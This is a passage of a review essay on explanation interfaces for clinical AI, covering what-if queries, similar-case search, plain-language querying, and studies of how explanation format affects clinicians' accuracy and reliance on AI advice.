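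The physicians who knew more radiology tended to start from the film and work up, while those who knew less tended to start from the diagnosis and work down. Linked levels suit both groups and resemble how radiologists talk to one another. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, recorded 13 radiologists and trainees as they explained 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. A typical explanation pointed to an area, named what was there in radiological terms, inferred a diagnosis, and suggested a next step such as a CT scan. The speakers hedged at every stage. A heatmap with a probability provides only the area and the diagnosis.

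CheXplain also let the doctor select a region of the film and see, for contrast, the same region from a normal film and an abnormal one. Another feature arranged films with the same observation by the AI's probability, so the doctor could see what "80 per cent" looked like. Four physicians and two medical students tried the prototype and rated these image comparisons its most helpful part.

Some of what the testers learned from CheXplain was wrong. Before using it, five of the six could not say why the AI had reached its result. Afterwards, all six said that it had compared the film with normal, abnormal and earlier ones, and Xie and colleagues counted this as better understanding. But the network takes a single X-ray as input and never received the patient's earlier films, which the interface displayed beside the result for the doctor's benefit. Two testers in particular believed that the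 AI had analysed them too. The links have a similar weakness, because only the observations came from the network. The research team had worked out much of the rest by hand from medical guidelines, and a radiologist had checked their work, so clicking on "pneumonia" showed reasoning based on those guidelines, not the network's own.

Xie and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how the system arrived at its output, from a justification, which brings in outside evidence that the output is right. Their surveys and design sessions suggested that doctors who send patients for X-rays often want justification. Giving it to them is fine as long as the screen separates what the AI used from what the designers added.

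The link between an explanation and what it explains can also be too weak. Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024), in *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, tested a program that classifies cells from the lining of the nose and gives a written reason for each classification. Three of the nine physicians could not tell which cell the text referred to when a picture contained several. In the planned design, image networks would first measure features such as a cell's colour, and a decision tree would then classify the cell from those features alone, so the written reason would be the path the tree took. How the networks measured the features would remain unexplained. Two physicians objected that the features were not the ones they would use.

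### Asking "what if?"

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), a paper on business-style data tools, distinguishes sensitivity analysis, its term for an ordinary what-if query, from goal seeking, which starts from a desired outcome and searches for the inputs that would produce it. A doctor who asks "What if the lactate were normal?" is doing sensitivity analysis. If she asks what would have to be different for the risk to fall below 0.20, the software must search for an answer, and the result is a counterfactual explanation.

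The ward doctor asks about lactate because she suspects that the blood sample stood too long before it reached the laboratory, which can raise the reading. Subtracting lactate's listed contribution of 0.09 from 0.34 would give her 0.25, but when the software re-runs the model with a normal lactate, it gives 0.24.

| | With the measured lactate | With a normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Base risk | 0.10 | 0.10 |
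| Lactate | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Breathing rate | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Age | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| White cells | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Temperature | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| All other factors | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Predicted risk | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The 0.09 is an average over the orders in which inputs can be added, with breathing rate sometimes before lactate and sometimes after. The what-if query includes breathing rate throughout, so the relevant figure is the 0.10 that lactate adds on top of it. Together, the high lactate and the fast breathing add 0.02 more than they do separately, and the formula splits this equally between them. Without the high lactate, the whole 0.02 disappears, including the half assigned to breathing rate, so that entry falls to 0.06 although the patient is breathing no more slowly.

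The gap can be larger than this, since it grows with the strength of the interaction. A gap can also arise because the formula measures lactate against its average effect in the reference group, while the doctor typed in one particular normal value. The two are equal here only because the example assumes it. Even a gap of 0.01 can matter. If the hospital's alert goes off at 0.25, subtraction leaves the patient on the list, but re-running the model takes her off it. An interface that offers what-if queries should therefore always re-run the model rather than compute the answer from the bars.

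Some tools query a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026) describes a program for exploring how the make-up of a cancer patient's care team relates to predicted risk. Its what-if step shows how the surrogate's output changes when the user lowers one attribute. The answer is only as good as the imitation, so the screen should make clear which model produced it.

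Most models will also return a risk for a patient who could not exist, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is above the systolic, or whose temperature was entered as 3.9 instead of 39. The software has to reject these inputs and show which limit they break. It must also update every value derived from the one the doctor changes. If the model uses the latest lactate, the day's highest and the trend, and the doctor changes only the latest, the imaginary patient can have a normal lactate and a high one at the same time.

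Inputs that usually move together are harder to handle. If a clinician sets the lactate to normal but leaves bicarbonate, another blood value, low, the query describes a patient with a different problem, perhaps kidney failure. Refusing such queries would be too strict, because real patients can have unusual combinations of values. Sheng and colleagues describe a display that plots the predicted risk for each value of an input above a bar chart of how many patients in the data had that value. Where the bars are short, the curve rests on too few patients to be reliable. All 12 health professionals they interviewed found the display interesting, though two warned that it requires some knowledge of AI. To check combinations of inputs as well, the software could count past patients who resemble the hypothetical one and show a warning when there are very few.

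Clinicians may also read a what-if answer as treatment advice, as some of the German cardiology staff did with their counterfactual table, although it predicts only what the model would output. One kidney specialist with 30 years' experience told Sheng and colleagues that he could use such a tool to adjust a patient's drugs and doses and see the effect on blood pressure. An ordinary risk model cannot support that use, because it has learned from records in which sicker patients receive stronger drugs and may well show a helpful drug raising the risk. The sepsis displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, which gave a risk for whichever treatment plan the clinician selected, are easy to read the same way. Predicting what a treatment would do requires a model built and tested to estimate treatment effects.

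### Steering a search for similar cases

A similar-case search also depends on a calculation that the clinician does not see. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, let pathologists steer it. Their Google prototype, SMILY, converts each tissue image into a list of 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates in a space where similar-looking images lie close together. A pathologist submits an image from a new patient, and SMILY returns the nearest images from past patients with their diagnoses, about 15 to a page. The nearest images are not always similar in the ways that matter for the diagnosis. For example, a large patch of harmless tissue may dominate the search when the pathologist cares about one small gland.

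SMILY offers three ways to correct this without altering the underlying network. The pathologist can crop the image to the gland, and the crop becomes the new query. She can pick results that show what she has in mind, and SMILY averages their coordinates and searches around that point. Or she can move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", a feature that helps distinguish a moderate grade of prostate cancer from a more serious one.

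For the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images showed each concept. A simple classifier then found the boundary between images with and without the concept, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary became the concept's direction, *V*. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the search from the original point *q* to *q* + 0.5*V*, and the search returns the images nearest to the new point. About 20 labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

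Pathologists who did not know which results were which rated how strongly the desired feature appeared, on a scale of 1 to 7. Cropping raised the average from 2.8 to 5.3, picking examples from 2.8 to 4.6, and the sliders from 2.6 to 5.4. Twelve pathologists then graded difficult prostate images with SMILY and with a plain ranked list. They found SMILY's images more useful and the work easier, and all 12 preferred it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, but a study this small could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

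When SMILY returned a surprising image, the pathologists wondered whether the software had made a mistake or detected something they had missed. So they cropped out the part they suspected of causing the result and searched again, a use of the tools that Cai and colleagues had not planned. This what-if query on an image gave them evidence about the search without any written explanation.

The sliders did not always work as intended. With the "fused glands" slider at its maximum, the interface returned some images of harmless connective tissue, whose small dots look like extremely fused glands. In an early version, moving the slider to the opposite end sometimes returned images with no glands, when users expected separate ones.

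A more serious risk comes from the tool for picking examples. Some pathologists felt reassured when more of the results showed the diagnosis they suspected. But once a pathologist has picked her examples, SMILY searches around their average and no longer uses the patient's own image. If she picks two images of the more serious cancer, she will tend to get more images of that cancer, whatever the patient has. Cai and colleagues recognised the danger of confirmation bias and suggested that software could point out refinements the user has not tried, or highlight results that favour a different diagnosis. The simplest safeguard may be to show the unrefined results for the patient's own image beside the refined ones.

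SMILY is a search tool that makes no diagnosis, so it does not yet explain one. If a hospital used a search like this alongside a separate diagnostic AI, the retrieved images would reflect the search network's measure of similarity, but the diagnostic model might group cases quite differently. To explain a diagnosis, the search has to use the diagnostic model's own internal representation of cases.

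### Asking in plain words

Typed questions can replace all the other controls, since a clinician can ask for the top five factors or pose a what-if question in a sentence. *TalkToModel* (2022) was an early example. It translates a question into a formal command, runs that command on the model, and puts the result into words. Its developers offered it to health workers, among others, for questions about models that predict disease, but left trials in doctors' offices to future work.

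If the ward doctor types, "Would she still set off the alert if the lactate were normal?", the software has to recognise a what-if query, choose a normal value, re-run the model, compare the new risk of 0.24 with the alert level of 0.25, and answer no. A language model given only the list of contributions may subtract lactate's contribution, get 0.25, and answer yes. One with no access to the model may write that lactate is an important marker of sepsis and that the risk would fall considerably, which is medically sound but does not answer the question.

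Even with the calculation in place, the software can misinterpret the doctor's question without the doctor noticing. "What if we ignore the lactate?" could mean a normal lactate, an average one, or no measurement, and each could give a different risk. The reply should therefore begin with the software's interpretation of the question, for example "Risk with lactate set to 1.0 and everything else unchanged: 0.24", so that the doctor can correct it if necessary.

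A language model can then safely word the reply, under some restrictions. Every number and every direction of effect must come from the stored result of a calculation, and a separate program can check this before the reply appears. Each statement about the patient should link to its source, as *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of a tool called AICare, also advises. General medical knowledge needs its own label, so that the doctor does not mistake a remark about sepsis for a statement about the diagnostic model. For some questions, no calculation exists. If the doctor asks whether the diagnostic model has taken the patient's recent surgery into account, and surgery is not among its inputs, the correct reply is that the model has no information about it. An unrestricted language model is likely to explain instead how surgery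 raises the risk of infection.

Checking programs are good at catching wrong numbers but much worse at catching wrong explanations. The sentence "Her risk is 0.34 because of her lactate, so lowering it should help" contains a correct figure, a partly true account of what contributed to it, and an unsupported claim about treatment. Fixed sentence templates would rule out the treatment claim, but the replies would be stiffer and the system could handle fewer questions.

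## What happens when explanations are made steadily fuller?

Progressive disclosure and top-k settings make sense only if showing a full explanation all at once does some harm. The most direct test with clinicians is an online experiment on breast cancer, run in 2024 and published as two papers. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) covers accuracy and trust, and *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) covers mental demand and stress. The figures here come from the preprints.

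### One program, four amounts of explanation

The 28 participants all worked in the United States. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists, and the other six had related jobs such as breast surgeon. They classified ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. One neural network outlined the suspicious area, a second chose among the three classes, and the program's overall accuracy was 81 per cent. Everyone judged ten images in each of five conditions, always in this order:

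- no AI;
- the AI's label alone;
- the label with a probability for each class;
- the label and probabilities with an outline of the suspected tumour;
- the same with a two-level outline, which separated areas of high and low confidence.

In the AI conditions, the clinicians rated their agreement with each suggestion and their trust in it from 1 to 5. Clinicians who rated their agreement below 3, the neutral point, then gave their own diagnosis. The researchers counted an agreement rating above 3 as giving the AI's diagnosis. After each set of ten images, the clinicians also rated the program, their mental demand and their stress.

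The table gives the average for the label alone and the change with each fuller version. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the extra information had no effect.

| | Label alone | With probabilities | With outline | With two-level outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.6% | +0.5 points (0.835) | −7.3 points (0.005) | −6.8 points (0.009) |
| Agreement | 3.22 | −0.05 (0.482) | +0.04 (0.640) | −0.15 (0.048) |
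| Trust | 3.03 | −0.05 (0.543) | +0.06 (0.465) | −0.15 (0.073) |
| Easy to understand | 3.18 | −0.29 (0.126) | −0.11 (0.566) | −0.46 (0.013) |
| AI seems accurate | 3.04 | −0.32 (0.011) | −0.04 (0.778) | −0.25 (0.048) |
| Time per image (no unit given) | 0.26 | +0.05 (0.338) | +0.01 (0.869) | +0.14 (0.011) |
| Mental demand | 1.71 | −0.04 (0.822) | −0.18 (0.262) | −0.11 (0.501) |
| Stress | 1.07 | +0.21 (0.185) | +0.39 (0.015) | +0.21 (0.185) |

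The clinicians were more accurate with every version of the AI than without it, and most accurate with the two simplest versions. Probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy, but either kind of outline lowered it by about seven points. The clinicians found the two-level outline harder to understand than the label alone, agreed with it less, and took about 55 per cent longer over each image. Trust did not change significantly. Across all the measures, Rezaeian and colleagues judged the plain label the best of the four designs.

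### Were the clinicians overloaded?

The obvious interpretation is that the extra information was too much to take in. Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the three researchers work, gave a similar account in a press statement, in which Asan warns against adding "cognitive load to the users" and mentions mistakes and possible harm to patients.

The clinicians' ratings don't fit this reading. They rated mental demand slightly lower with every fuller version than with the label alone, though none of the differences was significant. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the two-level outline increased mental demand, which contradicts their table. Stress rose significantly only with the plain outline, and it was lower with the two-level outline than with the plain one, although the two-level outline should have caused the most overload. The increase in stress (p = 0.015)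 is also weak evidence because it was the only significant result among six comparisons for demand and stress.

Low load ratings on a single question can't rule out overload. Like any load score, they may come from clinicians who simply followed the outline. That would be overreliance rather than overload, and shortening the explanation might not fix it.

Accuracy doesn't track the amount of information either. The two-level outline gives more information than the plain one, yet the clinicians did no worse with it. The whole drop in accuracy came when the program began to mark a place on the image.

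### The same order for everyone

Even that drop may have nothing to do with the explanation, because all 28 clinicians went through the conditions in the same order. Rezaeian and colleagues call their design an interrupted time series, but that method needs many measurements before and after a change to show whether the figures were already drifting. Here each condition had one block of ten images, and tiredness and practice both increased as the explanations became fuller. The pattern doesn't look much like simple fatigue, since tired people tend to hurry and these clinicians were slowest at the end, but the data can't exclude it. The comparison with no AI has the same weakness, because the clinicians always worked without AI first, when they had the least practice.

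The images may also have differed between conditions. Neither paper makes clear whether the clinicians saw the same ten images in every condition. If they did, they judged each one five times and may have remembered it. If each condition had its own ten, some sets were probably harder for the AI than others. A program that is right 81 per cent of the time will get a different number right in two random sets of ten images about three times out of four, and each extra mistake lowers the accuracy of a clinician who always agrees with it by ten percentage points. The observed drop is less than one image in ten. The p-values don't account for this, because the statistical model allowed for differences between clinicians but not between images.

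Average agreement in the four AI conditions was between 3.1 and 3.3, very close to neutral, and neither paper explains how a rating of exactly 3 counted towards accuracy. If many ratings were 3, the accuracy figures depend heavily on how those ratings were scored.

### A probable slip in the confidence figures

Rezaeian and colleagues also compared images by the AI's confidence, counting it as high when its top probability was at least 90 per cent. They concluded that high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the AI and so make more mistakes. In the abstract of the published version, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026, *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*) repeated this claim and also wrote that high scores "substantially increased trust". In the preprint's table, trust rose by only 0.10 of a point (p = 0.169).

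The accuracy figures are stranger. Compared with the label alone, accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the AI's confidence was low, with a p-value of 0.675, and 1.5 points lower when it was high, with a p-value of 0.020. The big difference therefore counts as noise and the small one as a real effect. This could happen if one estimate were far more precise than the other, so it is worth working out how precise each would have to be. An estimate's standard error, the usual measure of its imprecision, is roughly

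$$SE = \frac{|\beta|}{z}$$

where β is the estimated difference and *z* is the number of standard errors that matches the p-value (0.42 for 0.675 and 2.33 for 0.020). The standard error comes to 0.207 for low confidence and 0.006 for high confidence, a ratio of more than 30. For trust, agreement and time, the same sum gives low-confidence and high-confidence figures within about 5 per cent of each other. If the two p-values for accuracy changed places, those standard errors would match as well, at 0.037 and 0.036. The table very probably contains a slip.

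Which figures were swapped affects the claim about overreliance. If the p-values were swapped, the clinicians did significantly worse when the AI was unsure, and the claim loses its support. If the differences were swapped, the clinicians did 8.7 points worse when the AI was confident, and the claim becomes stronger.

The rest of the table slightly favours the stronger claim, though only the original data can settle the matter. The figures for trust, agreement and time are all consistent with about 56 per cent of the images having low confidence. At that proportion, the printed differences give an average accuracy of 68.3 per cent across the three versions that showed probabilities. Swapping the differences gives 69.1 per cent, which agrees with the accuracy figures in the first paper.

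Worse results at high confidence would not establish overreliance, because the clinicians did not give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Their agreement with the AI at high confidence also rose by only 0.11 of a point (p = 0.121).

### How a fuller explanation could do harm

If the outlines really did lower accuracy, the cause does not seem to be that clinicians spent more time reading the explanation and gave less attention to the image. They took almost exactly as long with the plain outline as with the label alone, and their accuracy still fell.

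Conflicting cues are a more likely explanation for the results with the two-level outline. For example, the label might read "benign" while the probabilities are 52 per cent benign and 45 per cent malignant, and the low-confidence area might be twice the size of the high-confidence one. Clinicians who have to decide which cue to believe will probably take longer, agree with the AI less readily and find the display confusing, and all three happened. Low confidence scores also lowered trust and agreement and added time. Some of this hesitation is desirable, because clinicians should slow down when the AI is unsure. But conflicting cues don't explain the results for the plain outline, where time and agreement hardly changed.

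With the plain outline, the clinicians trusted the AI and thought it as accurate as before, but they got more diagnoses wrong. Misleading outlines would explain this. If the program outlines the wrong area, or draws a smooth edge around a tumour whose ragged edge is a sign of cancer, a clinician may judge the wrong thing without noticing. Rezaeian and colleagues report how often the labels were right but not how often the outlines were, so readers cannot check whether the errors cluster on the bad outlines.

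Wrong marks mislead some readers. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes that imitated the output of an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. On 12 of the films the lungs had no lesion, and the box surrounded something harmless such as a nipple shadow. One radiologist read seven of these films correctly without the boxes and only two with them. The other two read all 12 correctly without the boxes, and 11 and 10 with them. An average over 28 clinicians would hide this difference between readers.

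A missing mark can be as harmful. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

### Where the reader looks

An explanation might also draw attention away from the image. The ultrasound experiment did not track eye movements, so evidence for this must come from other tasks. The closest comparison of a display with and without an explanation concerns nurses' shifts, not diagnosis.

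Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, asked 16 nurses and ward managers to wear eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI's suggestions for improving a ward's schedule. Each participant saw six suggestions with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Unlike the ultrasound experiment, the study balanced the order across participants.

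When the screen showed reasons for the suggestions, the median share of viewing time on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, and the share on the schedule fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. On average, participants spent about 162 seconds looking at the screen's three main areas in both versions. They therefore seem to have spent less time on the schedule to read the reasons, although the researchers found no reliable change in the seconds spent on each area. Participants accepted 4.5 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.4 without, and their confidence did not change either.

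Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured participants and replaced some of their checking. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the suggestions were good, so looking less at the schedule may have done no harm. Overload was a minor complaint. Three participants objected to the amount of text, and three did not notice the reasons at all.

In another part of the study, which parallels the two-level outline, the same people read forecasts of how many staff the ward would need, with or without a shaded band whose width represented the AI's uncertainty. Many took the band's highest point for the most uncertain day instead of its widest point, even with a note explaining how to read it. With the band, their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but they read the forecast itself about as well as without it. The band was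 hard to interpret, and those who did understand it often couldn't see what to do with it.

Eye-tracking studies of radiologists give less consistent results. In Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment, when the boxes were correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and looked at more of the lungs. All three radiologists read the films with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain part of the extra time.

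The opposite happened in a mammography experiment that Gommers, Verboom and colleagues describe in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The experiment included 12 radiologists and 150 women, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. With AI support, the radiologists spent longer looking at the lesions, looked at less of the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. Drawing attention away from part of an image is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does harm when that part contains the evidence needed for the diagnosis.

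### Other comparisons of more with less

Few experiments with clinicians vary only the amount of explanation, and most of those compare some explanation with none. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice either with or without a mark on the X-ray. Accuracy was highest when the advice was marked and labelled as coming from AI, and physicians who were not specialists in the task gained most. All the advice was correct, and marks may well reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong, so this result doesn't contradict the ultrasound one.

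Extra explanation can also have no measurable effect, as in the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* suggests that the advice alone may already have persuaded all the doctors who would be persuaded. Some of the doctors also commented that the factors in the explanation made no physiological sense.

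*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* avoids two of the weaknesses in the ultrasound experiment. Clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions with AI suggestions and then, at least two weeks later, with suggestions plus an explanation that named a feature and showed where it was. The images were therefore the same in both conditions, and fatigue had time to wear off. But all 117 clinicians in the explanation phase saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of their greater confidence.

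Reviews make the evidence for explanations look stronger than these comparisons do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34. Many of these results concern whether to explain at all, and some seem to credit the explanation with the benefit of the AI. In one such case, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included an explanation.

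Counting papers can also inflate the evidence on the other side. *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis* (Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues, 2026) again reports an interrupted time series with 28 clinicians, and adds interviews with 11 of them. Explanations did not significantly improve trust or performance in the study. The participants appear to be the same people, which would make this the third paper on one experiment.

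Who reads an explanation and what it contains may matter more than its length. In a dermatology experiment summarised in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experienced doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than lay people did, and in a radiology experiment a long written rationale helped the readers. Keeping every explanation short would have removed that help.

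## Which kinds of explanation help clinicians catch AI errors?

Two explanations of similar length can have very different effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

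The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice on each case written by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with any errors left in. One of these three groups read a short answer that named a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Another read a differential diagnosis, here a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each. The third read a step-by-step rationale that led to a single diagnosis.

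| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first entry) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points (p = 0.150) | 2.5 points (p = 0.446) | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25% | 63% | no such cases |
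| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis right, explanation right | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Followed GPT-4: diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81% | 75% | 94% |

The rationale beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the slightly longer list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Radiologists who read the list also repeated most of GPT-4's mistakes.

### Did the radiologists check the steps?

Spitzer and colleagues think that a radiologist can compare a chain of reasoning with her own knowledge and notice where it goes wrong. They suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete and discourages her from thinking of a sixth. They cite research on how people judge whether fault trees, which are branching diagrams of possible causes, are complete.

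In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful, inflamed eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The cause was a melanoma that had started inside the eye. The step-by-step rationale gave this diagnosis and linked it to the long blindness, the mass and the spread to the liver, all of which a radiologist could check against the description. The list gave metastatic carcinoma first, then four other conditions, each with a sensible-sounding reason, but it did not include melanoma.

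Lists probably have another problem besides apparent completeness. GPT-4's first entry was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the second entry was right. When the first entry was wrong, the radiologists still chose it most of the time, so the ranking may have influenced them.

There is weaker evidence that radiologists checked the steps. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, they followed GPT-4 about as often with the rationale as with the short answer, so the extra 126 words did not help them catch more errors. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was wrong, radiologists who read the rationale agreed 94 per cent of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty reasoning should have put off at least some of them, although a radiologist who already knows the answer may not care how GPT-4 reached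 it.

Part of the rationale's advantage probably came from GPT-4's accuracy, since it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave a short answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times out of ten, so the extra correct case could account for as much as 4.5 points of the 7.2-point lead. But when Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the rationale still outperformed the short answer (p = 0.016).

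Another analysis covered only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, and the rationale had no significant advantage there. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the rationale, 95.8 per cent with the list, 89.6 per cent with the short answer and 77.6 per cent without AI. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right on all of them, because readers of the list usually followed wrong advice and could hardly have reached 95.8 per cent otherwise. The comparison therefore shows that format matters little when the advice is right, but it doesn't show whether format helps clinicians catch errors.

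The evidence on errors is limited. GPT-4 was wrong on only five cases with the short answer, seven with the list and four with the rationale. It is also several generations old now, though it scored higher alone than any of the groups of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit more accurate models, since readers would have less wrong advice to reject. However, the remaining mistakes would be no easier to catch.

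Written reasoning did seem to help people catch errors in a task where they could test every step. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants who read a language model's rationale recovered from 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the best result among four kinds of support. They answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer. They still failed to recover from more than half of the mistakes, even though a logic question contains everything needed to test the argument. Radiologists have a harder job because they must also find what each sentence describes on the film.

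### True statements, wrong diagnosis

Pointing to the place on the film might therefore help. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 films in four sets of 20, in random order. The AI's suggestion appeared alone in one set, and with a heatmap, a written explanation or both in the other three. The AI suggested one finding per film, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the films so that the AI was right on 70 per cent of them. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

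Across all the films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But on the films where the AI was wrong, participants did 7.3 points worse with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points worse than with a heatmap alone.

Accurate texts misled participants the most. When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. A correct explanation can easily support a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier example of the 70-year-old whose film shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, "There is an opacity in the right lower zone" is true, and a doctor who looks will find it. But the opacity could be fluid or collapsed lung as easily as pneumonia, so the diagnosis may still be wrong.

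Kayser and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps when its quality matches the correctness of the AI's answer. With good explanations for right answers and poor ones for wrong answers, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. With the reverse pairing, the same display lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06), and a heatmap alone lowered it by 4.9. A heatmap over the wrong part of the chest is a useful warning. Text gave less warning, because participants' accuracy depended less on its quality. Better explanations could therefore make matters worse. If programs learn to describe films more accurately without also improving their diagnoses, more wrong answers will come with true descriptions.

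Participants preferred text, ranking it first or second in 78 per cent of their rankings and the heatmap third or last in 77 per cent. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the same program made all the predictions. A developer choosing by preference would have picked text, which did worst when the AI was wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations of skin conditions also swayed lay people, whether the model was right or wrong.

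Heatmaps do not reliably help clinicians catch AI errors either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure using a biased AI. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 points even with explanations, which did not help them recognise the bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) attributes the finding to Jabbour and colleagues and says the explanations were visual.

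Explanations in a radiologist's own vocabulary may have the same drawback. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules, small round shadows that may be cancer, using the program's verdict alone, the verdict with scores for the nodule's features, or the verdict with scores and typical examples of those features. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria. The explanations improved accuracy when the program was right but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the program was wrong.

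### Evidence to compare and evidence to read

An interface can also give clinicians material to compare with the patient and leave the conclusion to them. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays that physicians had already labelled with that diagnosis. If the AI suggests fluid around the lung, the clinician sees four clear examples of fluid and decides whether the new X-ray looks like them. The researchers call this verification, as distinct from explaining how the AI reached its answer.

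The study included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 films, three with each of four displays, and the AI was right on two-thirds of the films. The table's last column combines the first two in that proportion.

| | Films the AI got right | Films the AI got wrong | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| AI's diagnosis and optional heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
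| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

Solomon and colleagues give the overall accuracy with examples as 70 per cent, but that is the figure for the films the AI got right. On those films, accuracy was five points higher with examples than with the plain diagnosis, but each estimate has a standard error of about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. On the films the AI got wrong, the examples made no difference. Those films were hard, since physicians without AI got only 24 per cent of them right.

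The examples may have failed there because all four showed the diagnosis the AI had suggested. If the AI labels a tumour on a film as fluid, the physician sees four pictures of fluid. She has to notice the mismatch herself, with no help in working out what else the shadow might be. Adding examples of the next most likely diagnosis would let her compare the film with both, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this.

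Examples may help physicians who are unsure. When physicians reported low confidence in their answer, they were right about 30 per cent of the time with examples, 15 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 10 per cent with the heatmap. But each display had only about 200 answers in total, so these low-confidence groups must have been small.

Clinicians can also check citations, but in one study the checking itself went wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, in which the program had highlighted the relevant sentences. They rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own.

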